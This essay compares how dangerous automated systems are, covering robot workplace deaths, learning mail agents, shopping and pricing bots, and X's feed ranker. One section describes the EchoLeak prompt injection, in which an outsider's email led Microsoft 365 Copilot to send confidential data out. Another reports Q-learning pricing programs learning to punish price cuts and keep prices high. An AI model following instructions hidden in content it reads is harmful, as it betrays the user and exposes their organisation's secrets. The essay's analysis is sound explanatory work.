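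On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, became the first person killed by a robot. The machine weighed a ton and fetched parts from storage. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, it had begun running slowly, and Williams reportedly climbed into the storage rack to get parts by hand. The robot's arm struck him in the head and killed him instantly. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, adds that the robot kept working and nobody found him for half an hour.

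Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. They claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. The jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. The verdict doesn't establish every claim in the lawsuit, but the robot kept working for half an hour after killing Williams, so it evidently had nothing that detected people and stopped it.

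### Forty-one deaths

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), looked for later cases in a federal census of fatal work injuries. The census had no code for robots, so he searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths over a 26-year period.

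In 32 of the deaths, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, and 32 happened in manufacturing. At least 24 of the workers died during maintenance of the robot. Layne could identify the kind of maintenance in 17 cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These robots mostly worked in cages or cells that kept people out, but someone has to go inside when the machine jams.

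Layne thinks he probably missed some deaths, because some descriptions were too brief or used other words. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. The two counts may have been based on different definitions of a robot.

Either figure is small for a country the size of the United States. Carr (2023), in *Robotics research in other industries*, reasonably presented Layne's 41 deaths as evidence that traditional robots "have a good safety record". There were 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while annual worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, though comparing American deaths with worldwide installations is crude. The arm is still dangerous in the sense used here because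 it can kill anyone within its reach, and its good record depends heavily on keeping people away from it.

### When reacting makes a machine safer

Suppose an engineer fits a light curtain, a row of light beams, across the entrance to the arm's cell and wires it so that a broken beam cuts power to the motors. The arm now responds in time to the most important change in its surroundings, a person entering the cell. This makes it less dangerous and raises its strict score on the weak notion from one to two, the same as Herbert's.

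A light curtain in a factory does much the same job as a module in the lowest layer of the research robot Allen, which halted the robot whenever something was directly ahead. If that counts as reactivity in Allen, it would be odd not to count it in the light curtain, though one might object that a light curtain is only a safety switch and has nothing to do with agency.

During maintenance, workers usually shut off the arm's power and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. This precaution, called a lockout, removes the arm's autonomy. The same machine can therefore become safer by gaining one agent property or by losing another, so a total score can't measure danger, even when comparing two versions of one robot.

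The reactivity criterion doesn't specify what the response should be, and reactivity protects people only when the machine makes the right response to the right event. Herbert's hand also responded to a broken beam, by closing, and in a powerful industrial gripper the same response could crush someone's fingers. Layne describes a death in which somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker. MCAS also responded promptly, but to a false reading.

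Better sensing also encourages companies to take down the cages, which puts more people near robots. The newest figures come from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which found 1,076 claims, 76 percent of them from work in which people and robots collaborated. Most of the injuries were minor. About 85 percent of the claims involved no more than a week off work, and only one led to death benefits. In about a fifth of the cases the robot had no power, and many workers had simply strained a muscle or fallen.

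Yearly claims fell by 51 percent over the period, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards for collaborative robots may have contributed. Claims alone can't show whether uncaged robots that sense people are safer than caged ones that don't, because that depends on how many of each there were and how long people spent near them. Existing sensors seem to leave gaps in protection. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, calls for guards, collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact.

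## Mail-filtering agents

The robot Herbert could do little harm because its arm was weak. The harm a program can do depends on which files and accounts it can change. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a program that could change one person's mailbox. The program scores higher on the agent criteria than a thermostat, MCAS or Herbert.

Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted a mail agent that would learn one user's habits by watching, much as a new secretary does. Mail programs of the time could already sort messages by rules, but users had to write and update the rules themselves. An engineer could instead build in knowledge about mail, but it would then be the same for everyone. Maes and Kozierok expected learning by watching to work only where people repeat themselves a lot and habits differ from person to person, which is true of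 mail.

### From old messages to a new action

Each time the user acts on a message, the agent stores the situation and the action as a pair. The situation is a list of features, such as the sender, the people copied in, keywords from the subject line, and whether the user has read the message or replied to it. The action might be saving the message in a certain folder. The agent keeps the pairs themselves, without turning them into general rules, and deletes the oldest when its memory is full.

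When a new message arrives, the agent measures how far it is from every stored case. It multiplies the distance between the new and old values of each feature by a weight, then adds up the results. Two senders are close together if the user has tended to treat their messages the same way, whatever their names are. A feature gets a large weight if its value in the new message has been a good predictor of what the user did in the past.

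The agent then takes the nearest few cases, for example five, and scores each action that occurs among them:

score of an action = sum of 1/d over the nearest cases in which the user took that action

Here d is the distance from the new message to the old case, so closer cases count for more. The agent predicts the action with the highest score and computes its confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × n/N

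In this formula, d₁ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the closest case with any other action. N is the number of nearest cases considered, and n is the number of those within a set maximum distance. Of these, n₁ have the predicted action and n₂ have a different one, with n₂ counted as at least 1. The part in brackets is large when the cases with the predicted action are closer and more numerous than the others. The last factor lowers the confidence when few of the old cases are similar to the new message, as often happens with an inexperienced agent. A negative result counts as zero.

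The user sets two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. If the agent's confidence is above the lower threshold, "tell-me", it suggests the action. If its confidence is above the higher one, "do-it", it carries out the action without asking and adds it to a report the user can read at any time.

### Hockey pools and mailing lists

In *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, Fleming and Cohen give an example that the agent handles badly. The user keeps messages from David Fleming in a folder called David and messages about the hockey pool in a folder called Hockey. Then David Fleming writes about the hockey pool. The sender has a weight of 0.90 and the subject a weight of 0.88, and the other features hardly matter. The four nearest cases are two messages from David on other subjects, at distances of 0.8714 and 0.8892, and two messages about the pool from other people,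 at 0.9086 and 0.9090.

The score for the David folder is 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892, or 2.272. The score for the Hockey folder is 2.201. David scores higher, but if all four cases are within the maximum distance, the confidence is only 1 − (0.8714/2) ÷ (0.9086/2), or about 0.04. The agent would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that and file the message by hand. Fleming and Cohen thought the agent should ask the user in such cases, provided it didn't ask too often.

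An easier message, with invented numbers, shows how the thresholds work. The message comes from a mailing list. In four of the five nearest cases, at distances of 0.2, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.4, the user filed the message in a folder for the list. In the fifth, at 0.5, the user deleted it. Filing scores 5 + 4 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 14, and deleting scores 2. If all five cases are close enough to count, the confidence in filing is 1 − (0.2/4) ÷ (0.5/1), or 0.9. This is above the do-it threshold of 0.8 that the user set for filing, so the agent files the message.

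If the user had instead deleted the four closest messages and filed the fifth, the agent would, by the same arithmetic, be 0.9 confident that it should delete the new message. But this user has set the do-it threshold for deleting at 0.95, so the agent would only suggest it. Maes and Kozierok let users set the thresholds separately for each action so that actions that are harder to reverse could require more confidence.

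The agent's confidence is a comparison of distances, and the formula doesn't tie it to an error rate, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean that the agent is right nine times out of ten. Maes and Kozierok therefore showed users a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, with the confidence of each, to help them set the thresholds.

### Simulated users and real mail

Most of the early numbers come from a related program that used the same method to handle meeting invitations. Kozierok and Maes (1993), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, invented a research group of a professor, her director and six students, and gave each person a timetable and preferences. They wrote several months of meeting requests, chose how each person would respond, and gave the requests to seven agents one at a time. Wrong predictions became much rarer as the agents gained experience.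 Confidence in correct predictions rose while confidence in wrong ones stayed low, which is necessary for the thresholds to work.

Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that these users were more consistent than real people. By then, they had also tested the mail agent only on simulated users, and they called the results encouraging without giving an error rate.

*Collaborative Interface Agents* describes an experiment in which a later version, for the commercial mail program Eudora, watched a graduate student deal with about 100 real messages. The agent needed around 40 examples before it could consistently make suggestions, even with a tell-me threshold of only 0.1. It made mistakes early, and again near the end when a new pattern appeared in the student's mail.

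*Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents* (Payne, Edwards and Green, 1997) reports the most useful test, done at another university with a similar agent called Magi. Magi had to predict which of 12 mailboxes each of 408 messages belonged in. A nearest-neighbour method related to Maes and Kozierok's was right 57 percent of the time on average. A method that derived if-then rules from the same messages was right 65 percent of the time but took 30 to 40 times as long. Both were nearly perfect on two large mailing-list digests, whose messages all look much alike.

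These agents were supposed to act only on predictions with high enough confidence. An agent that acted on every prediction and was right 57 percent of the time would misfile more than two messages in five, but the average doesn't show how many of the mistakes had high confidence. Magi had a separate confidence threshold for each kind of action. Payne and colleagues reasoned that a user can tolerate a message in the wrong mailbox, but that deleting a message or forwarding it to someone else is more serious and should require more certainty.

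### Agents that consulted one another

The mail agent meets the Franklin-Graesser definition. It monitors a mailbox for weeks or months, acts on it to pursue a built-in goal, and affects what it later observes because the user reacts to its actions. It also has autonomy and reactivity in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense. Unlike the thermostat, it is autonomous in Russell and Norvig's stricter sense, because its behaviour depends mostly on its own experience.

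The original version's social ability is doubtful, because the agent communicated with its user in what could hardly be called an agent-communication language. It showed its state through a small cartoon face, which could look surprised, confused or pleased, and explained its suggestions by pointing to similar past messages.

The Eudora version, called Maxims, clearly meets the classic agent criteria. *Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) describes a common protocol that let a new agent ask other users' experienced agents for help. If an agent had too little experience to make a confident prediction, it described the message to its peers and asked what their users would do with it. Each reply contained a predicted action and a confidence level. The agent kept a trust value between 0 and 1 for each peer and each class of message. The value rose when the peer's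 prediction matched what the user did and fell when it didn't, and it moved further if the peer had been very confident. With one experienced peer's help, a student's agent made confident and accurate suggestions from the first day.

Pro-activeness is the hardest criterion to judge, as it was for Herbert. Maxims offers help that nobody has asked for, but usually only because a message has arrived or the user has finished reading one. It can also look for better advisers before it needs them, by sending old cases to peers it has never used and comparing their answers with what its user did. That seems close enough to taking the initiative towards a goal. Maxims therefore meets all four criteria on the lenient reading, while on the strict reading it meets three and has a strong claim to the fourth.

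Social ability also brought new risks. When several peers recommended the same action, the agent used the highest confidence any of them gave, whether or not it trusted that peer. Suppose a trusted peer recommends deletion with a confidence of 0.4, and a peer with a bad record recommends it with 0.99. If deletion wins, the agent treats it as a prediction with a confidence of 0.99, which is above the do-it threshold of 0.95, and deletes the message. The agent also disclosed something about the user's mail to other people's agents when it asked them questions. These problems mattered little among colleagues in one laboratory but would have mattered on an open network.

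### What people worried about

Maxims could prioritize, sort, archive, forward and delete messages. A single agent chose only among actions that its user had taken before or taught it. It worked in one mailbox. If it filed a message wrongly, the user could find the action in the report and move the message back.

The thresholds were weaker protection than they seem, because users chose them. Someone who set the do-it threshold for deletion at 0.1 would have lost mail, and might not have been able to recover it after reading about the deletion in the report. The agents' record is also weak evidence of safety, since few people used them. The main reason to call them harmless is that they could do little. Losing a message could be serious, but the agent handled messages one at a time for a user who was there to see the result.

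Critics at the time were mostly concerned with control. Ben Shneiderman, a user-interface researcher, argued that a sophisticated agent would leave people feeling that they had lost control and no longer understood what was happening. Maes and Kozierok took this argument seriously. They hoped to avoid the problem by having their agent start out knowing almost nothing, so that users could learn how it made decisions while it learned their habits. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* similarly complains that researchers were working hard on smarter agents and much less on how they would fit into people's lives.

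In a 1995 interview quoted by Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes herself expected people to ask who is responsible when an agent takes up too much time on a machine or ends up "purchasing something you don't want on your behalf". Her mail agent couldn't buy anything, so the worry was about other agents, such as the shopping programs that appeared at about the same time. Maes was otherwise optimistic. In a part of the interview kept by Elon University, she guessed that her mail agent would become a product within two years and hoped that agents would make people feel "more in control".

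### A mail assistant that follows what it reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mail, documents and chats for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

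In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions, and send confidential material to the outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it, and said it had not affected any customers. While the flaw existed, Copilot was still dangerous in the sense used here, because it could have leaked a company's secrets in ordinary use.

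The comparison with Maxims is slightly uneven, but it is instructive because Copilot is more dangerous and less agent-like. When used this way, Copilot answers a question and stops, rather like the spell checker that runs only on request. It converses with people and responds to what they ask, but it takes no initiative, so it has less claim to autonomy than a program that sorts mail unattended.

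Maxims had access to one mailbox, while Copilot could search most of what an employee was allowed to read, so a single malicious email could expose documents unrelated to mail. Maxims compared the sender and the subject keywords with those of old messages. A stranger who forged David Fleming's address could have got a message into the wrong folder, but nothing in the body could have given the agent a new order. A language model receives the user's question and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. Reading the body is also what makes the model useful, because it has to do so to summarize a message. Much more recently, Maes told Rogers that agents are still easily tricked, even though the models behind them have improved.

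A user can move a misfiled message back and sometimes recover a deleted one, but can't undo the disclosure of a document to an outsider. By Maes and Kozierok's reasoning, sending a document to a stranger should have had a very high do-it threshold. But setting a threshold for each action works only if the designer has listed the harmful one, and to anyone using Copilot, it appeared to be only answering a question.

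## Shopping agents and pricing programs

The mail agents of the 1990s worked inside one user's mailbox. Programs that shop or set prices deal with other people's businesses, and often with other programs, so their effects depend partly on what those other programs do. The earliest shopping programs only compared prices.

### ShopBot's two phases

ShopBot was a price-comparison program for online shops, which Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, built at the University of Washington. Earlier programs of this kind needed hand-written code for each shop. ShopBot needed a description of the type of product, such as software or music CDs, and the address of each shop's home page. It worked out the rest in a learning phase, which took 5 to 15 minutes per shop:

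1. Follow links from the home page and collect the forms on the site. Discard any that ask for things like a name and a phone number.
2. Fill in each remaining form by comparing the words beside each box with a list of synonyms for product details.
3. Search for products that don't exist, such as "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", to learn what the shop's "not found" page looks like.
4. Search for several popular products. Remove the top and bottom that the successful pages share, and break the rest into lines.
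5. Ignore the wording of each line and keep only its pattern of formatting codes. Score each pattern by how many of its lines contain text, a price or the expected product details. Treat the pattern with the highest score as the shop's format for listing products.
6. Keep the form that led to the highest score.

This worked because most shops list every product in the same format and start each one on a new line. Popular products also tend to come in several versions, so product listings usually outnumber the other lines on the page.

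In the shopping phase, a user named a product. ShopBot filled in every shop's form at once, picked out the lines that matched each shop's format, and sorted them by price. It couldn't tell an upgrade from the full product, so cheap upgrades tended to appear at the top.

Doorenbos and colleagues asked seven people who were new to online shopping to find the best prices for four software products. The table gives the average for each group.

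| | ShopBot (3 people) | Web search and a list of 12 shops (2 people) | Web search only (2 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 13 min 20 s | 112 min 30 s | 58 min 30 s |
| Netscape Navigator | $30.71 | $38.21 | $40.95 |
| Hummingbird eXceed | $373.06 | Not found | $610.00 |
| Microsoft Word | $282.71 | $282.71 | $294.97 |
| Intuit Quicken | $42.95 | $41.50 | $42.95 |

Seven people are too few to say much about prices, but the difference in time is large. The list of shops slowed people down, probably because checking twelve sites by hand is tedious. Someone in that group also found Quicken for less than ShopBot did, at a shop ShopBot didn't cover.

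### Was ShopBot an agent?

ShopBot's designers called it an agent, but the part that people used ran when somebody asked and then stopped, much like the payroll program. That part therefore fails the Franklin-Graesser requirement to act over time. The learning phase was a little more agent-like, because each link ShopBot followed and each test search it made determined what it read next. But that phase also stopped after a few minutes, and ShopBot had to repeat it if a shop redesigned its pages.

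On the strict reading, ShopBot fails the Franklin-Graesser definition and meets one of the weak notion's four criteria. That criterion is autonomy, which ShopBot meets because it can tell which lines are products without being shown. On the lenient reading, it meets the definition and all four criteria, since submitting a form can count as communication and searching for forms can count as initiative.

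Researchers in the field also used the word "agent" loosely. *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* (Guttman, Moukas and Maes, 1998) defined agents as "personalized, continuously running and semi-autonomous" but included price-comparison programs that ran only on request.

ShopBot couldn't buy anything. If it made a mistake, the user might waste some time or miss a better deal.

### Agents that haggled

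Kasbah, an online marketplace from the MIT Media Laboratory, fits the criteria much better. Chavez and Maes, in *Kasbah*, compared its selling agents to classified ads that go out and look for buyers. The user gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and the agent lowered its asking price as the deadline approached. Buying agents instead raised their offers over time. Neither kind of agent used artificial intelligence techniques.

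Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues tried a slightly simpler version at a one-day event in October 1996, described in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. They gave each of 171 visitors three objects and 50 "bits" of play money, and sold wine at the end of the day for 70 bits a bottle. Suppose a visitor wanted 60 bits for a camera but would accept 30. An "anxious" agent lowered its price in a straight line, so halfway through the day it would ask for 45. A "greedy" agent followed a cubic curve that left most of the reduction until the end, so it would still ask for about 56 halfway through.

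On its turn, a selling agent found the buying agent with the highest current price and queried it for that price. It then made a binding offer at the buyer's price or its own, whichever was higher, and the buying agent accepted or rejected it. Chavez and colleagues wanted agents to make offers as well as answer them, because no trades would happen if every agent waited for the others. By the end of the day, 510 of the 625 agents had made deals.

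A Kasbah agent passes the Franklin-Graesser definition and meets all four of the weak notion's criteria, even on the strict reading. It ran for hours without direction, exchanged messages with other agents, responded to offers and sought out deals. The marketplace software did tell each agent when to take its turn, but only so that many agents could run on one computer. This simple program therefore scores higher on the strict reading than the mail agent Maxims, whose pro-activeness was debatable.

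The system was harmless because each agent could trade only one object, within price limits its owner had set, and people handed over the goods themselves.

Some visitors bought more than they could pay for. A few had misunderstood their agents and others had assumed they could get credit, but the underlying problem was that the agents had no information about how much money their owners had left. If a visitor with 50 bits created three buying agents with a limit of 40 bits each, the agents could spend 120 bits in total without any of them exceeding its limit.

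### Why shops blocked BargainFinder

Andersen Consulting's BargainFinder, whose launch Kephart and Greenwald (2001) date to 1995, compared music CD prices. It caused more friction than Kasbah, though it was less of an agent. According to Guttman and colleagues, it asked nine shops for prices, and a third of them blocked all its requests. These shops offered other services on their websites and didn't want to compete on price alone. But about as many little-known shops asked Andersen Consulting to include them.

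Blocking didn't work for long. Jango, a later program, sent its requests from the user's own browser, so they looked like requests from ordinary customers.

In *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*, Crowston and MacInnes (2001) explained the blocking with a small game between a cheap shop and an expensive one. They used illustrative numbers for the change in each shop's profit.

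| | Expensive shop accepts the program | Expensive shop blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap shop accepts | Cheap +2, expensive −3 | Cheap +1, expensive −2 |
| Cheap shop blocks | Cheap −1, expensive +2 | No change for either |

The cheap shop does better by accepting, whether or not the expensive shop blocks. Since the cheap shop will accept, the expensive shop loses less by blocking. Crowston and MacInnes therefore expected most shops to resist comparison when all sold identical goods and the same few were cheapest for nearly everything.

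CD prices fit this prediction fairly well. For *Price Behavior in a Market with Internet Buyer's Agents*, Crowston collected prices for 73 CDs from 15 sellers. One seller had the lowest price on 31 of the 55 CDs it stocked, while seven sellers didn't have the lowest price on any CD.

Sellers of computer equipment did not fit the prediction that expensive sellers would avoid comparison sites. Crowston and MacInnes gathered 560 days of prices for nine products from shopper.com, a comparison site that listed 75 sellers of those products over the period. Three sellers were, on average, among the three cheapest for four products each, and 18 were above the median price for everything they offered. Yet sellers apparently supplied their prices to the site willingly. Crowston and MacInnes admitted that their data made the puzzle harder, but suggested that some buyers might care about reputation or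 service, or that sellers hadn't yet realized how harsh the competition would be.

The data also weakly support the idea that comparison makes prices converge. The standard deviation of prices fell by about two cents a day, but another measure of their spread did not change significantly.

None of this makes BargainFinder dangerous. When a shop loses customers to a cheaper one, that is ordinary competition, and the customers benefit.

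### Price wars between programs

In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) expected sellers to respond with their own programs for adjusting prices automatically. They simulated a market with five sellers and 1,000 buyers. Each item cost a seller 0.50, and no buyer would pay more than 1. Three quarters of the buyers used a shopping program and bought from the cheapest seller, while the rest chose a seller at random.

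Under one pricing rule, a seller chose the most profitable price, assuming the other sellers would keep theirs. This usually meant undercutting the cheapest rival by the smallest possible step, 0.002. When all five sellers used the rule, prices fell steadily until undercutting no longer paid.

Undercutting is worthwhile only down to a price of 0.53125. A seller who charges 1 gets only a fifth of the random buyers, or 5 percent of all sales, and makes 0.50 on each, which comes to 0.025 per item sold in the whole market. The cheapest seller gets the same 5 percent from random buyers, plus the 75 percent from buyers who compare prices. At 0.53125, it makes 0.03125 on 80 percent of sales, which is also 0.025. Below that price, a seller earns more by charging 1. The others soon do the same, the last cheap seller raises its price to just under 1, and the undercutting starts again.

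Another rule, derivative following, used no information about buyers or rivals. The program changed its price in small random steps, kept moving it in the same direction until its profit fell, and then reversed direction. Five such programs pushed prices up almost to the maximum. They sometimes started price wars, but these usually involved only two sellers and were easily disrupted because they depended on the exact size and timing of each step.

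For comparison, Greenwald and Kephart simulated sellers who drew their prices at random from the game-theoretic equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing strategy alone. The last column is calculated from these sellers' profits, assuming that nearly every buyer bought.

| Pricing rule | Information it used | Average profit per seller | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Full knowledge of the buyers | 0.0255 | about 0.63 |
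| Undercutting | Buyers and rivals' current prices | 0.0515 | about 0.76 |
| Derivative following | Its own profit | 0.0841 | about 0.92 |

Buyers paid the most when the pricing programs used the least information. The undercutting program and the derivative follower both meet the Franklin-Graesser definition, and on the strict reading both have autonomy and reactivity but neither social ability nor pro-activeness.

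However, a smarter seller could easily exploit derivative followers. If all five sellers charged 1, each would make 0.10 per item sold in the market, but a seller that charged 0.998 while the other four stayed at 1 would make about 0.40. A seller that noticed this would switch programs, so these simulations don't show that high prices would last.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that are harder to exploit. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics* had also compared with simpler pricing rules. In the main experiment, two programs each chose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous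 round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible states.

For every state s and price a, the program stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total profit it can expect from now on if it charges that price. After each round it updates one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, and δ is the weight on future profit, 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the highest estimate in the next state is 5.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. In each round, the program either charges the price with the highest estimate or tries one at random. It picks at random every time at first, about two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 percent of the time after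 a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 percent is the profit under competition and 100 percent is the profit the firms would make by acting together as a monopoly. Across 1,000 runs, markets with two programs averaged 85 percent. Markets with three programs reached 64 percent, and those with four reached 56 percent. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate except by setting prices.

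To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too. For example, if both had settled on 1.78, the second program dropped to about 1.54 on average. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the first program lost more from this punishment than it gained from the cut. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, their profits were close to the competitive level.

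This is why Calvano and colleagues call the result collusion. They don't use the term for high prices that arise because programs fail to find a better strategy. Customers pay high prices in either case, but the difference affects whether those prices will last.

On the strict reading, a Q-learning program meets the weak notion's criteria of autonomy and reactivity, and arguably pro-activeness, because it tries new prices unprompted. It has no social ability in the ordinary sense. A Kasbah agent therefore meets more of the criteria, although it can't learn and never overcharged anyone by more than a few units of play money.

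The experiment's main weakness is that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behavior stabilized, which would take years if each round lasted a few minutes. But they began to raise prices much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. Another weakness is that the experiment's simulated markets were much simpler than real ones.

### German petrol stations

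The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. German stations have to publish their petrol prices, so both programs and researchers can track them closely.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from their behaviour. Two of them explain in a summary (Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*) that they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these shifted sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

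Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't, so Assad and colleagues based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, since head offices probably helped stations pay for it. They found that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by roughly 15 percent. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 percent.

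Stations in these fully automated markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in Calvano and colleagues' experiments.

The exact figures are uncertain. An earlier version by Assad and the same coauthors put the average rise at 9 percent, and the rise in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software at 28 percent. No one could see which software a station used, either. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, a shared supplier might have coordinated their prices, which is a different mechanism from separate programs learning to punish each other. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively.

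American lawsuits have also focused on competitors that get pricing software from the same supplier. By mid-2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 suits against RealPage, claiming that its software for setting rents let landlords coordinate on higher prices. Another suit made a similar claim about hotels in Las Vegas.

It is debatable whether the petrol programs count as dangerous. If a station normally makes 8 cents on a litre, a 40 percent increase in that margin costs the driver about 3 cents a litre. That is trivial for one driver but adds up to a lot of money across a country. Competition law may not help drivers, because it mostly targets explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov thought a firm acting alone could lawfully adopt such software in most countries.

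### Testing one program at a time

A petrol station's pricing program would get the same score whether or not the station across the road had one too, but margins rose only when both stations had one.

In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pairs of pricing programs learned to keep prices high. The researchers then matched each program with one from another pair. Each program kept its training and estimates, but the average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The programs had learned to cooperate with a particular partner. They adapted to their new partners in less than a tenth of the original time, though their profits didn't fully recover.

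Treating the whole market as one system, as Franklin and Graesser treated the robot Herbert as a group of agents, would not fix the criteria. The original pairs and the newly matched pairs would still get the same score, because they consist of the same programs doing the same kind of thing.

The better response is to test what the programs do together. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulation of its market. The result would depend heavily on the choice of rivals. If an authority tested a program against an unfamiliar rival and stopped too soon, it could see fairly competitive prices even though the program keeps prices high in practice.

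## Recommender algorithms

A recommender algorithm chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Its choices change what users do next, and its makers then train it on that behavior. The best-studied recommenders order social media feeds, and critics blame them for making people angrier and more politically extreme. Whether a recommender is an agent depends on how much of the surrounding system one counts as part of it.

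### How a ranker fills a feed

In August 2026 X, the social network that used to be called Twitter, released the code for its main feed, For You. The release included the weights that the code gives to different kinds of response, Slashdot reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, traces what happens when a user opens the app. With the training that goes on in the background, the process is roughly this:

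1. Gather candidates. X describes two sources, the accounts the user follows and a search through everybody else's posts. Together they supply a few thousand posts.
2. Predict responses. For each post, a model estimates about sixty things, mostly the chances that this user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, report it and so on.
3. Combine the predictions. The program multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results.
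4. Adjust and sort. Posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score, and repeated posts by one author lose more. The program keeps the top 50, removes any that break the rules, and shows 35.
5. Log what the user does with those posts.
6. Train the model again on the logs.

Suppose the program must rank three posts, all by people the user follows who don't follow them back. The percentages in the table are invented, and the weights are four of those X published in August.

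| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to cheap rail travel | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Angry political post | 8% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.42 |
| Holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.27 |

The political post, for example, scores 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.005 × 20 − 0.0005 × 234, or about 0.42. The photo comes last even though the user is far more likely to like it than any of the other posts.

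The ranking can change while the predictions stay the same. If an engineer halves the weight on copying a link, the guide's score falls to 0.30 and the political post ranks first at 0.37. If the weights stay the same but the photographer follows the user back, the photo ranks first, because X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other. This raises the photo's score to 0.57.

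The weights apply to predictions about one user, not to counts of what other people have done. Reports are so rare that the predicted chance of one is usually tiny, and the large weight on reports mainly keeps that chance from being negligible in the sum. After the release, some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

X often changes the weights in its ranking formula. In the version Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the code by a user named Mick, lists four increases between August and early December 2026 in the penalty for posts that a user would probably mark "not interested".

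Even with the weights, the code reveals only part of how the algorithm works. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the models learn from records of users' past behaviour, which the company can't publish without violating their privacy. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that earlier versions of the code contained explicit political preferences, and that any such preference is now in the trained model. Researchers have to run experiments on people to find out how a feed affects them.

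### One ranking or the whole system

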